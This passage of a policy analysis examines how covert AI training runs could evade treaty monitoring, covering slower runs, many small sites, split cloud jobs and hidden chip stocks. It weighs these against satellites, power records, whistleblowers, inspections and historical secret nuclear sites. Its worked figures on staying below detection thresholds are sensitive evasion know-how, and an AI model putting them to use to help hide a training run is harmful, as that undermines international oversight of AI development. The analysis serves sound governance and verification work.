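Nobody has measured a for any detection method, but how each method works gives a rough idea of its value. For scheduled inspections, a is close to 0. If inspectors visit a site once a year and can recognise undeclared work, they will find a run that lasts all year, however few chips it uses. For whistleblowers, a is probably between 0 and 1, because a secret project needs managers, engineers and guards at any size, and four times as many chips don't need four times as many people.

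Running slower makes a training run harder to detect in power records when random fluctuations hide its load. The number of readings an analyst needs to notice a steady load then falls with the square of the load, which gives an a of about 2. If the load stands out clearly, the first reading shows it, and a further increase makes little difference. For satellites, a also varies with the size of the site. Satellite detection works about as well for a 40 MW site as for an 80 MW one, but becomes unreliable at around 10 MW. Stretching a 10^26 FLOP run from 90 days to a year would reduce the site's power from 42 MW to about 10 MW.

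An operator buys chips before the run, and each extra chip adds to the chance that a seller talks or an investigator notices. A longer run needs fewer chips and doesn't repeat the purchase, so stretching out the run always reduces the risk that comes from buying them.

An operator faces all these methods at once. Suppose half the risk in the 90-day example comes from staff, with an a of 0.5, and half from power readings, with an a of 2. The safest run would then last about 143 days, but the extra time would only lower the chance of discovery from 22% to 21%. A two-year run would raise it to 31%. One method that works about as well on small sites as on large ones is therefore enough to make very long runs unattractive.

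A slow run also produces a less valuable model. With algorithms improving threefold a year, a rival could match a two-year run of 10^26 FLOP with about 10^25 FLOP by the time that run ended. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites estimates of this yearly gain from 3-fold to 60-fold. At the top of that range, a rival would need less than 2 × 10^24 FLOP after one year. This matters most to a company that has to sell its model against newer ones. A state that wants a particular ability loses only time. If a treaty slowed research, even a company might accept a run of about two years, the limit that the longest-run formula gives in that case.

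Running more slowly is not enough on its own to get around the strictest proposal, because the largest cluster that Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored needs five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. To finish sooner without a larger cluster, an operator would have to combine several sites.

### Training one model at scattered sites

Exchanging results after every training step takes a fraction of a second inside a data centre, but would be far too slow over the internet. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that for a model the size of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion weights, trained across sites with a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, each exchange would take about eight days and the whole run about 5,000 years.

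Researchers have found ways to send much less data between sites. In DiLoCo, a method Google DeepMind published in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites average their accumulated changes to the weights. Google DeepMind found that sites could take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance. Sites can also compress what they send, for example by sending only the largest changes and adding the rest to a later exchange. In principle, making exchanges a hundred times less frequent and a hundred times smaller would reduce Epoch AI's 5,000 years to six months.

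Copies that train separately drift apart, and their average is worse than a single well-trained copy. Epoch AI estimates that training at eight sites instead of one is like losing a third of the computation, and that a developer using 10,000 sites might need six times as much computation as in one data centre. Each site must also have enough memory for a whole copy, which limits the size of the model. Some developers avoid this limit by giving each site only a few of the model's layers, but the sites then have to exchange intermediate results constantly.

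### What a split run would cost

In simulations from May 2026, Rahman tested whether a well-funded developer could exceed compute thresholds using only sites within the limit of sixteen H100-equivalents. The sites had ordinary internet connections of 100 megabits per second, and the developer had up to 740 days. Rahman assumed the authorities were searching with satellites, heat measurements, power and water records, internet monitoring and physical inspections. The simulations cover pre-training only.

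| Threshold crossed | Hardware cost | Sites | What the model would be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (Scher and colleagues) | $1.6 million | 2 | 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^25 FLOP (EU AI Act) | $31 million | 34 | 6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| 10^26 FLOP (California SB 53) | $3.8 billion | 4,706 | 2 × 10^25 FLOP |

The last column gives the computation that a single data centre would need to train an equally good model. In the bottom two rows, it is lower than the threshold because small sites lack the memory for a large model. The developer has to train a small model for far longer than is efficient, so each extra FLOP improves it less. At the top threshold, $3.8 billion of hardware produces a model about as good as one trained in a single data centre with the computation used for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Rahman thinks the adjustment is too harsh for moderate overtraining, because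 developers often overtrain small models on purpose to get a model that is cheaper to run.

This is somewhat reassuring for a regulator who cares about a model's ability rather than whether its training run technically crosses the threshold. In Rahman's results, the cheapest run that produces a model equivalent to more than 10^25 FLOP of training costs $441 million, 14 times as much as merely crossing the threshold. But Rahman looked for the cheapest way to reach each raw total, so there may be a cheaper way to reach that quality.

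Splitting a run so finely is also a poor choice at the top of the range. A single hidden site of about 4,000 H100s could do 10^26 FLOP in the same two years, and its hardware would cost about $200 million at Rahman's prices, a nineteenth of the cost of the split run. An operator who feared satellites more than inspectors would probably choose something in between. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of 20 data centres with 5,000 H100s each. Even if distribution made the run 30% longer, the sites would finish 10^26 FLOP in about 38 days, less than half the time a typical frontier run takes. Each would draw about 6 MW, which is below the level where satellites work well.

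Rahman's figures are less certain for larger runs. The efficiency estimates come from experiments with models of up to 16 billion weights and up to 16 copies, and the simulations extend them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. With more cautious assumptions about one of the losses, a run on 2,000 sites produces a model worth about half as much. Rahman also assumes that the developer has tens of trillions of tokens of good text for the largest runs, more than anyone has yet assembled from the open web. The result for 10^24 FLOP needs much less extrapolation, since a public run has already come within a factor of two of that size.

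### How far public runs have got

That public run is Covenant-72B, a model with about 72 billion weights that volunteers trained over the internet. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that it used 1.1 trillion tokens, and that sites compressed what they sent by a factor of more than 146. Rahman puts the training computation at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. On a test of general knowledge, the model answered 67.1% of questions correctly, compared with 65.6% for Meta's similarly sized Llama 2, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Better training data since Llama 2's release in 2023 may explain part of the result, and Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison does not control for differences in data.

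Several later projects sound larger or newer, but they used less computation. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe Pluralis-8B, which 330 contributors trained in 40 days, mostly on consumer graphics cards. The system got 63% as much training out of its hardware as a data centre would have. Orion-100B has 100 billion weights, more than Covenant-72B, but its developers stopped it after about two days to save money, according to Cruz, in *Orion-100B*. The usual approximation for training computation is six FLOP for each weight and each token, which gives these totals:

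| Run | Weights | Tokens | FLOP | Share of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 6% |
| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 48% |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | 3% |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 7 × 10^20 | under 0.1% |

Another claim, from 0G, concerns a model with 107 billion weights, but 0G acknowledges that it is based on a short test with a simulated internet connection. The network that trained Covenant-72B has since hosted a 70-day competition to improve a model, but the resulting model, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, has only 10 billion weights.

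Epoch AI found that the largest training runs conducted over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If that growth had continued from Covenant-72B, a public run would have passed 10^24 FLOP in mid-2026 and would pass 10^26 around the end of 2027. Runs since March have fallen behind that pace. Epoch AI thinks the methods could work at frontier scale and that the main obstacle is collecting enough chips. It doubts that volunteer networks will catch up with the frontier this decade.

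A volunteer network is a weak guide to what a government could do, because a government could buy the chips and control every site, so it wouldn't have to guard against strangers who contribute false results. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of enforcement methods, warns that if distributed training keeps scaling, outsiders could within a decade lose the ability to detect frontier training physically. This is compatible with Epoch AI's forecast. A hidden project breaks the rule once it passes the legal threshold, which may be far below the frontier.

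### More sites, more chances of discovery

Each additional site is another place where a neighbour, an electrician or an inspector might notice something. If every site has the same chance p of discovery during the run, and discoveries are independent, the chance that observers find at least one of n sites is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In Rahman's simulations, a run at the scale of GPT-4 needs 101 sites and one at the scale of Llama 3.1 405B needs 625. The table also includes the two-site run that crosses 10^24 FLOP and the example of 20 larger data centres.

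| Chance of discovery per site | 2 sites | 20 sites | 101 sites | 625 sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 46% |
| 1% | 2% | 18% | 64% | over 99% |
| 5% | 10% | 64% | 99% | over 99% |

If observers have only a 1% chance of finding any particular site during a two-year run, they would take about 200 years on average to find it. With 625 sites, they would still find the first after about four months on average, leaving more than a year and a half of the run. With 101 sites, the first discovery would take about two years on average, so it would often come after the run had ended.

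Dividing a cluster into n equal sites multiplies the exposure by n^(1 − a), where a is the exponent from the stretching calculation, so splitting helps the operator only if a is above 1. A split run also needs more chips. Rahman's 101-site run has an efficiency of 26%, so it needs almost four times as many chips as a single cluster would. With that penalty, splitting reduces the exposure only if a is above about 1.4. That is probably true of detection by satellites and power readings when the sites are small, but probably not of detection through staff and suppliers.

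Once an operator has divided a run into sites of the maximum size, running it more slowly hardly changes its exposure to detection. A run that takes twice as long needs about half as many sites, so the total number of site-months stays about the same. It falls slightly because training is more efficient with fewer copies of the model.

The table's weakest assumption is that each site's chance of being found is independent of the others, since similar sites may all escape detection for the same reason. Suppose there is a 50% chance that observers' methods work on small sites. If they work, observers find each site with a probability of 2%, and if not, they find none. The average is still 1% per site, but the chance of finding at least one of 101 sites falls from 64% to 43%. If the methods have only a 10% chance of working, but find each site with a probability of 10% when they do, the chance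 of finding at least one is 10%, and a thousand more sites would not raise it above that. Adding sites makes discovery nearly certain only if observers have at least one method that works on sites of that size.

Dependence between sites can also work against the operator, because the same company may have bought all the chips, the same few technicians may have installed them, and the same people may pay the rent. A customs officer who questions one supplier could then find dozens of sites without visiting any. Rahman expects that inspecting a single site could expose the wider operation, since that site may hold records of the others. In the usual form of distributed training, each site also has a complete copy of the model, so inspectors could see that the model is much too large for sixteen chips to have trained alone.

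Inspectors would learn less from other designs. In the system that Avraham and colleagues built, no participant holds all the weights. Rahman also cautions that a regulator who finds a site may be unable to prove that it belongs to a network. Losing a site may not stop the run either, because newer training methods continue when some sites drop out. Rahman therefore recommends that inspectors coordinate visits across the whole suspected network. This means waiting until they have identified most of it, which lengthens the detection lag but gives the operator less chance to move the latest checkpoint before they arrive.

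### Splitting work among cloud accounts

A company without its own chips could try to divide a run among several cloud accounts or providers. Researchers call this compute structuring, after the crime of splitting a bank deposit into amounts too small to report. Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that cloud companies could catch most of it using information they already collect.

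Seferis and Fist's plan assumes that fewer than ten cloud providers can host a frontier run, that each checks its customers' identities, and that they share reports on large jobs with one another or with a regulator. Providers would record each job's total operations, its speed and how fast its servers can communicate. A job over the limits on all three would count as training, and a job over only one or two as possible training. If the legal cap is 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging jobs from 10^24, so that the parts of a divided run are visible.

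Software would then go through each customer's flagged jobs and add up the ones that belong together:

- If jobs follow one another, it adds their operations, since a customer may be resuming training from a saved checkpoint.
- If jobs run at the same time, it adds them when they exchange more than a set amount of data.
- If the customer disguises training as something else, the job still shows up, because fake activity can add to its computation and traffic but can't reduce them.

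The plan also covers slow runs. Seferis and Fist assume that a developer wants a new model within about 18 months, and they consider a system "effectively safe" if it forces the run to take three years or more, because frontier models will have advanced by then. They would therefore set the speed limit to flag any run fast enough to finish a frontier model in less than three to four years. For 10^26 FLOP in three years, the limit would be about 2,700 H100s at 40% utilisation. The argument would be much weaker under a treaty that froze progress, since a model that took three years might then still be the best in the world.

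Seferis and Fist say their method fails in one case, when training needs almost no communication between sites. They considered this unlikely at the frontier because experiments had covered only models of up to a billion weights. Covenant-72B is about 70 times that size, so that reason is weaker now. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) is less optimistic, predicting that split runs will be hard to detect unless cloud providers share information. It notes that the machines that trained INTELLECT-1 communicated only once every 38 minutes, and that operators could probably disguise such a pattern.

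The two views are easier to reconcile if we specify who is watching. A cloud provider can see a customer's large job and knows that ordinary training has little reason to send data to another company's servers, so even brief, compressed exchanges could look odd. An outsider who sees only encrypted internet traffic lacks that context. The detection plan therefore depends mainly on providers cooperating, which is most likely within one country or a group of allies. Seferis and Fist call this cooperation the main challenge, and a political one. They have not tested the method on real cloud records, so nobody knows how many honest customers it would flag.

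Low thresholds would produce many more false alarms because they would flag a great deal of ordinary business. If the cap were 10^24 FLOP, the same three-year rule would flag any customer using more than about 27 H100s. Keeping the same hundredfold margin for divided runs would mean flagging jobs of 10^22 FLOP or more, which sixteen H100s at 40% utilisation reach in 18 days.

### Which counter-measures would work

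Rahman rates six counter-measures by how well they would work if governments adopted them. The ratings are judgements, and the simulations don't test them.

| Counter-measure | Against companies and other private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
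| Memory limit on unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

No countermeasure is rated highly effective against a state. In the simulations, cutting each site's internet connection from 100 to 10 megabits per second raises the cost of a 10^25 FLOP run split across many sites from $31 million to $2.8 billion. But a site with hundreds of thousands of dollars' worth of chips can easily afford a fast business line, so a government would have to slow almost everyone's connection.

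Traffic monitoring fails because internet companies can't read encrypted data, and a split run can pass 10^25 FLOP with less than 40 megabits per second at each site. Rahman compares this with the average upload speed of an American household connection, 57 megabits per second. The comparison makes the traffic seem slightly more ordinary than it would be, because few households use their full speed around the clock, and 40 megabits per second comes to about 430 gigabytes a day. But plenty of businesses send that much, so a search for heavy users would still produce a very long list.

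Low-communication training also weakens the proposal to put slow links between groups of chips in declared data centres. The links would have to be too slow even for compressed training, and links that slow might interfere with permitted work. Inspectors would have to keep lowering the speed limit as compression improved.

Splitting a run makes whistleblower programmes more useful because someone has to buy, install and repair equipment at every site. The number of potential informants therefore grows with the number of sites, whereas a small team could run one secure data centre. Rahman suggests as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties that result from their reports. Whistleblower programmes are rated low against states because a programme in one country has little reach into a foreign state's project.

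Financial investigators could also look for the purchases. Rahman thinks a private company in a market economy would struggle to hide $441 million of spending on AI hardware. Spending of $1.6 million would be much easier to overlook.

Challenge inspections are short-notice visits to suspected sites. They have a precedent in the nuclear agreement that let the United States and Russia inspect each other's sites 18 times a year. At that rate, visiting 625 sites would take almost 35 years, so inspectors can't search for a network this way and can only confirm one that other methods have found.

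The memory limit is Rahman's own proposal. Existing and proposed rules define a large cluster by its computing speed, but a split run depends just as much on how large a model each site can hold. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a cluster of them can stay under a speed limit while holding a much bigger model. Rahman would require registration of any cluster with more speed or memory than sixteen H100s, which have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. A later passage in the proposal mentions 4,000 gigabytes instead, so the exact limit needs clarifying. Ordinary research workstations would fall well below either figure.

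In the simulations, the limit cuts the largest model that fits at one unregistered site from 240 billion to 91 billion weights. An operator then needs about five times as many sites for a model of the same quality, and a 10^25 FLOP run costs about 50% more. The extra sites probably matter more than the extra cost. If observers had a 1% chance of finding each site, going from 34 sites to 170 would raise their chance of finding at least one from 29% to 82%.

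Barnett thinks a memory limit might be enough. If it isn't, governments could require owners to register smaller clusters, but they would then have to track far more equipment and intrude on more owners. Barnett also considers advances in distributed training difficult to reverse, because researchers can't take back a published method. For this reason, the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose would restrict further research on distributed training.

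None of these changes does much about the cheapest violation, a two-site run that crosses 10^24 FLOP for $1.6 million. That run already fits within Rahman's memory limit, so the limit would not raise its cost. Halving the permitted size of unregistered clusters would mean four sites instead of two, but with a 1% chance of discovery at each site, the total chance would rise only from 2% to 4%. Chip records could still reveal such a run, but only if they were almost complete. If 32 chips were missing from a stock of 100,000, inspectors would have to check about 9,400 serial numbers at random for a 95% chance of noticing even one missing chip.

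## How long secret programmes have stayed secret

Even a two-site run on 32 unregistered chips needs people to buy the chips, install them and write the training code, and those people know things that satellite images can't show. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* lists spies, unintentional leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by inspectors among the ways to check an AI agreement. It expects these to be ready in under a year, sooner than most of the technical tools. It is harder to estimate how soon they would expose a hidden training run. No government has publicly exposed one, so the best evidence comes from other secret programmes.

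### Finding out what a site is for

Sensors can show that a site exists and roughly how busy it is, but an insider can explain its purpose. After the US strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, overhead images could show damaged buildings, but not how much equipment the Iranians had moved out beforehand or where they had put their enriched uranium. Iranian officials presumably knew both, so informants and intercepted communications might be particularly valuable, according to American University's *What damage did the US do to Iran's nuclear program* (2025). An engineer at a hidden data centre would likewise know whether the chips were training a model, how large the run was and who had ordered it.

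Intercepted messages reveal parts of the same knowledge. A message about late cooling pumps suggests only that somebody is building something, but one about a new model's test scores means that training is under way. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that agencies looking for hidden computing might eavesdrop on AI developers, data centres and chip makers.

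Cyber-espionage could reveal even more, because large clusters run software that assigns jobs to chips and logs each job. An agency that could read those logs might see a run on the day it started. If the operator kept the cluster off the internet, the agency would probably need help from an insider.

The lag from these sources therefore tends to be either very short or very long. Suppose an agency has a 20% chance of already having a source inside a project, and otherwise no prospect of getting one within a year. Its chance of detecting a run is then about 20%, whether the run lasts a month or a year. The constant detection rate used earlier describes this badly, because it implies that longer runs are more likely to be detected.

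Personal events also affect when a secret gets out. An employee may talk after losing a promotion, falling out with a manager or getting permission to travel, none of which has much to do with the training schedule. Governments may then add delay by watching a site until they are sure of its purpose, or by hesitating to show allies evidence that would expose the source.

AI may change how well these methods work. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make technical intelligence cheap and flood agencies with noise and disinformation, which would make human sources more important. It also warns that the other side's security services may use AI to predict where intelligence officers will operate, which could make human sources harder to meet.

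### How many people can keep a secret

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was one of the most tightly guarded programmes in US history. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* reports that there were still more than 1,500 investigations into unauthorised disclosures. If the project had employed its peak workforce of about 125,000 people for three years, that would be about 0.4 investigations per 100 workers per year. The true rate was somewhat higher, because the workforce was smaller for much of that time.

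A rough model multiplies the number of people by the time in years and by each person's yearly chance of leaking. If L is the result, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − exp(−L). The table covers 18 months of preparation and a 90-day run. In the middle column, every leak reaches someone looking for the project, and in the last, one in a hundred does.

| People in the project | Every leak reaches observers | One leak in 100 reaches observers |
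|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 0.3% |
| 500 | 97% | 3% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 30% |

Who hears a leak matters as much as how many leaks there are. Most wartime disclosures about the Manhattan Project were presumably careless remarks that no foreign government heard, and Germany and Japan seem never to have learned what the project was for. But the Soviet Union heard about British work on a bomb in 1941, the year before the Manhattan Project formally began, and later had sources inside the American project. A declassified page described by the Federation of American Scientists praises the project's counterintelligence agents, one of whom worked as a hotel clerk for over two years, but Soviet agents still got through.

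The Manhattan Project also widely used compartmentalisation, telling workers only what they needed to know for their own tasks. Many operators of its uranium plants did not know what they were making. An AI project could divide knowledge similarly. Electricians and technicians would know that a building held thousands of chips, but perhaps only a few dozen researchers would know that a training run broke an agreement. A leak from the electricians or technicians could start an investigation, but observers would still need to find out what the chips were doing.

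Closed states have kept much larger groups quiet. The Soviet biological weapons programme expanded from 1973 under cover of a civilian organisation called Biopreparat, and came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments had suspicions, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in 1979. They learned how large the programme was in 1989, 16 years after the expansion began, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected during a trip to Paris.

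### Whistleblowers in another state

Pasechnik's case shows the limits of paying whistleblowers abroad. Someone inside a foreign state's project has to hear about the scheme, contact it without being noticed, and believe that the money and protection are real. They may also have to get their family out first. Reward programmes like those Congress is considering for chip smuggling can lead people who are already free to report to do so sooner, but they don't help anyone leave a country that won't let them go.

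They should work better on people who help the project from outside. The trade in chips, transformers and cooling equipment often goes through foreign warehouses, banks and shipping agents, whose staff can talk to an investigator at much lower risk. Baker and colleagues point out that a data centre contains many specialised components besides AI chips, so suppliers' public statements and confidential records could also help reveal a hidden site. Outside helpers would mostly know about the preparation period, and few would know when the training began.

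An agreement could give inspectors better access to insiders. In 2002 the UN Security Council gave inspectors in Iraq the right to interview people outside the country and to bring their families out. The inspectors hardly used this right before the war began in March 2003, so it is unclear how many scientists would have agreed to leave. To detect a 90-day training run before it finished, inspectors would have to identify, invite and interview even a willing witness within weeks.

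### Four secret sites

Secret nuclear plants and military sites give a rough idea of how long intelligence agencies take to identify a hidden project when they are looking hard. Natanz and Fordow are uranium enrichment plants in Iran, Al-Kibar was a nuclear reactor in the Syrian desert, and Krasnoyarsk was a Soviet radar in Siberia. The dates below come from public statements by inspectors and governments and from later histories, and the starting dates are uncertain by a year or so. A site counts as confirmed once inspectors or a government could say with confidence what it was.

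| Site | Construction began | First suspicion | Confirmation | Operation | Found before operation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | 2001 | By August 2002 | February 2003 | First uranium gas in June 2003 | Yes |
| Fordow | 2006, with earlier work in 2002–2004 | Several years before 2009 | September 2009 | December 2011 | Yes |
| Al-Kibar | 2001 | About 2005 | Spring 2007 | Almost ready in mid-2007 | Yes, by a few months |
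| Krasnoyarsk | About 1980 | July 1983 | January 1984 | Never finished | Yes |

An Iranian opposition group in exile announced the existence of the nuclear site at Natanz at a press conference in August 2002, though US agencies seem to have known about it already. Analysts then published satellite images, and the head of the IAEA saw the centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) in February 2003. By then Iran had been working on centrifuges for about 17 years, and had secretly tested some with uranium gas in a Tehran workshop. Observers found the big construction project fairly quickly, but for more than a decade they missed the small-scale work that made it possible.

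US officials said they had watched Iran's Fordow site for several years before they were confident, in 2009, that it was an enrichment plant. Iran told the IAEA about the plant a few days before the American, British and French leaders announced it. A tunnel in a mountain can have many uses, so part of the delay was a choice to wait for better evidence. Observers of a three-month training run could not wait several years.

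Syria's reactor at Al-Kibar is the clearest case of human or cyber sources identifying a secret project after satellite images had proved inconclusive. US agencies had noticed an unexplained building in the desert by about 2005, but the Syrians had disguised its shape, and nobody could prove what was inside. In the spring of 2007, photographs taken inside the building showed a reactor similar to one in North Korea. Press accounts say Israeli agents had copied the images from a Syrian official's computer. The photographs confirmed the reactor's existence about six years after construction began and only months before it could have started operating.

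American satellites took about three years to find the Krasnoyarsk radar, although it was enormous. Its position was then enough to show its purpose, without an informant. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country and face outwards, but this one was deep inside Siberia and faced across Soviet territory. Moscow said that it was for tracking objects in space, and admitted the violation only in 1989.

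All four sites became known before they operated, but they took years to build, and observers needed between two and six years to confirm what they were. OpenAI's Abilene campus went from bare land to running chips in 16 months, so a 90-day training run there could have ended after 19 months. At the pace of any of the four cases, confirmation would have come after the run had finished.

### The cases nobody found

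The four cases make detection look quicker than it is, because the table can't include programmes that nobody discovered. Some known programmes also stayed hidden until after they began operating. Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq worked on enriching uranium at Tuwaitha, its main nuclear centre, while IAEA inspectors came about twice a year to check declared material in other buildings there. In November 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall of about 2,000 centrifuges inside a former fuel factory at Yongbyon, a complex that satellites had photographed for years. Their hosts said work on the hall had begun in April 2009 and the plant had started running days before the visit.

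The enrichment hall at Yongbyon is probably the closest of these cases to an AI site in a converted building. Its builders used an existing building at a known complex, finished in about 19 months and changed little that was visible from above. Foreign agencies already suspected North Korea of enriching uranium, but the outside world learned about this hall because the North Koreans chose to show it.

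Experts also disagree about how many sites one discovery implies. After Iran announced in late 2009 that it would build ten more enrichment plants, the Federation of American Scientists' *The Revelation of Fordow+10* argued that Fordow was probably one of many similar sites, because its planned capacity suited neither a commercial nor a military purpose on its own. A senior analyst at another research group did not take the announcement seriously and expected a single small secret plant instead. Nobody has since published proof of a large network, which could mean that none existed or that observers missed it.

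A missing case can substantially change the estimate of M, the mean time to detection. If the chance of discovery is constant, the best estimate of M is the total time that all the programmes stayed hidden divided by the number of discoveries. The four sites took about 2, 3, 6 and 4 years to confirm, which gives an M of 3.75 years. Adding the Soviet biological weapons programme, which took 16 years, raises M to 6.2 years.

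| Cases | M | Chance of detection within a 90-day run | With 18 months of equally visible preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four sites | 3.75 years | 6% | 37% |
| Four sites and the Soviet biological programme | 6.2 years | 4% | 25% |

Five cases are far too few for a reliable average. The chance of catching an AI project before it finishes is about a third or about a quarter, depending on whether the Soviet case belongs in the sample. Counting a programme that is still secret would lower the estimate further.

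### How an AI site differs

Several things would make a secret AI project easier to detect than earlier secret programmes. Commercial satellites now photograph most of the world far more often than spy satellites did in 1983, when the Krasnoyarsk radar was being built. Advanced chips come from unusually few suppliers, and a large data centre needs far more electricity than a centrifuge plant.

The differences that favour the operator seem more serious. Data centres are quicker to build than nuclear plants, and inspectors would have far more innocent ones to rule out. Nuclear work also leaves physical evidence. In 2003 IAEA inspectors found particles of enriched uranium in the Tehran workshop after Iran had renovated it, and in 2008 they found uranium particles at al-Kibar after Syria had cleared the site. A finished training run leaves records and weights, and the operator can move or delete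 both. Inspectors who reached an AI site a year late would probably have to rely much more on witnesses than nuclear inspectors do.

Intelligence agencies have also made nuclear programmes a priority for decades, and they have specialists who know which valves and steels to look for. But nobody outside the agencies knows how much attention they give to hidden AI computing. CNAS proposed in 2025 that the US government make information about export-control violations a top intelligence priority and set up a joint team to pass it to the Commerce Department, which suggests that the existing arrangements were weak.

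### The AI Futures Project's estimate

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a US forecasting group, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. The two governments trace existing chips, control the supply of new ones and move nearly all of them into data centres that both can audit. Because neither side trusts the other in the scenario, the group also published a supplement on covert projects, in which it estimated how much computing China could hide.

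The estimate starts with the chips that the two governments could find. Most are in data centres too big to hide, and records from companies such as Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC should lead to many others. Under the plan, these methods are expected to locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author wrote some of the plan's text. A covert project could use the remaining 1.5%.

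The supplement then considers a Chinese effort to divert chips that begins a year before the agreement, with both governments acting competently. Readers discussing the plan have quoted its result as an 80% interval of 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power hidden without the United States getting unambiguous evidence of a violation, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Someone from the project replied that this figure did not yet account for detection.

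The numbers are converted to one scale using the scenario's assumed world total of about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029. The conversions are approximate because the agreement takes full effect a year later, when the total would be larger. The last column assumes 40% utilisation.

| Quantity | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Time for a run of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
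| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 15 days |
| Covert project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 6 days |
| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 2 days |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1 day |
| Chips not located | 3 million | 1.5% | 1 day |

Even the smallest of these projects could finish a run at California's threshold in about two weeks. Observers would have almost no chance of detecting the run in that time, so they would have to find the diversion beforehand or the project as it kept operating afterwards.

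The quoted figures cover only the diversion of chips. When a reader suggested that a pause would use up the United States' lead in AI, the AI Futures Project replied that this would be true only if observers couldn't discover covert projects after they had started. It thinks observers would very likely discover a covert project with 500,000 H100-equivalents, but is less sure of this. In the scenario, both sides are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have better ways of auditing AI systems and reliable lie detectors. In one reply, the AI Futures Project put the chance that such lie detectors would exist in the scenario at about two thirds, so the confidence in 2040 depends partly on an invention that might not arrive.

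The project's members consider the whole analysis a best guess. They had different intuitions about covert projects while writing it, and they think more work could improve the estimates considerably. They also think hidden projects become much more worrying if an agreement starts late, when AI systems already do a large part of AI research.

### Criticisms of the estimate

Koopmanschap and Barten could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, but that about a million, or 5% of the total, would remain unaccounted for. That is more than three times the 1.5% that the plan leaves untraced. They conclude that nobody can rule out with full confidence a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding the larger one would be difficult.

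Epoch AI's central estimate of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 also comes to about 3% of the world's stock in April 2026. This suggests that the AI Futures Project's upper figure of 1.4% depends heavily on assuming competent enforcement. The figure could still be right, because an agreement would give investigators more powers, and many of the smuggled chips are probably in ordinary commercial data centres that China would declare.

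In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman disputes that the system needs no trust, because each side would have to trust the other's first declaration of its chips, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and the rules for judging evidence. If the first declaration is wrong, later checks of the declared chips would not reveal the error. Friedman adds that the plan goes from early prototypes to almost complete accounting in about three years, although the project itself rates much of the work as not started or behind schedule.

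Another critic, commenting on the AI Futures Project's post, thinks the plan prepares for the wrong kind of cheating, because governments have more often used quiet, deniable violations than secret sites that would cause a scandal if discovered. The critic suggests that a state might hide forbidden research inside the traffic of monitored data centres, and asks the project to estimate how much could pass unnoticed. Human sources would be especially useful against this, since there would be no extra building to find.

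Some readers think the project worries too much. One proposed a version of the plan in which governments also destroy the factories that make advanced chips. The project objected that a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips might matter more in that version, because its operator could keep improving its algorithms while negotiations over restarting AI research dragged on. The reader was less worried about covert projects and put the chance that espionage would uncover one at over 70%. The reader also doubted that either government would take the risk, and pointed out that chips may wear out after about five years. Another participant doubted that fear of AI would remove the incentive to cheat, because a government could always gain by being slightly ahead.

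The 70% estimate is one person's judgement and has no time limit. If it covered ten years, M would be 8.3 years, and the chance of discovery would be about 3% within a 90-day run and 19% within 21 months. A secret programme could therefore have a high chance of eventual discovery but very little chance of discovery during a single run.

Discovery becomes more likely as the years pass, and one commenter listed reasons why it might speed up. Officials retire or change their minds, people may become less tolerant of hiding chips, and intelligence agencies accumulate evidence. An operator would also need spare parts or be tempted to sell the chips. But the agreement may not last long enough for these things to happen. Friedman reports that the plan's own analysis gives a roughly 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously weakened within ten years.

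### Intelligence agencies with their own means of monitoring

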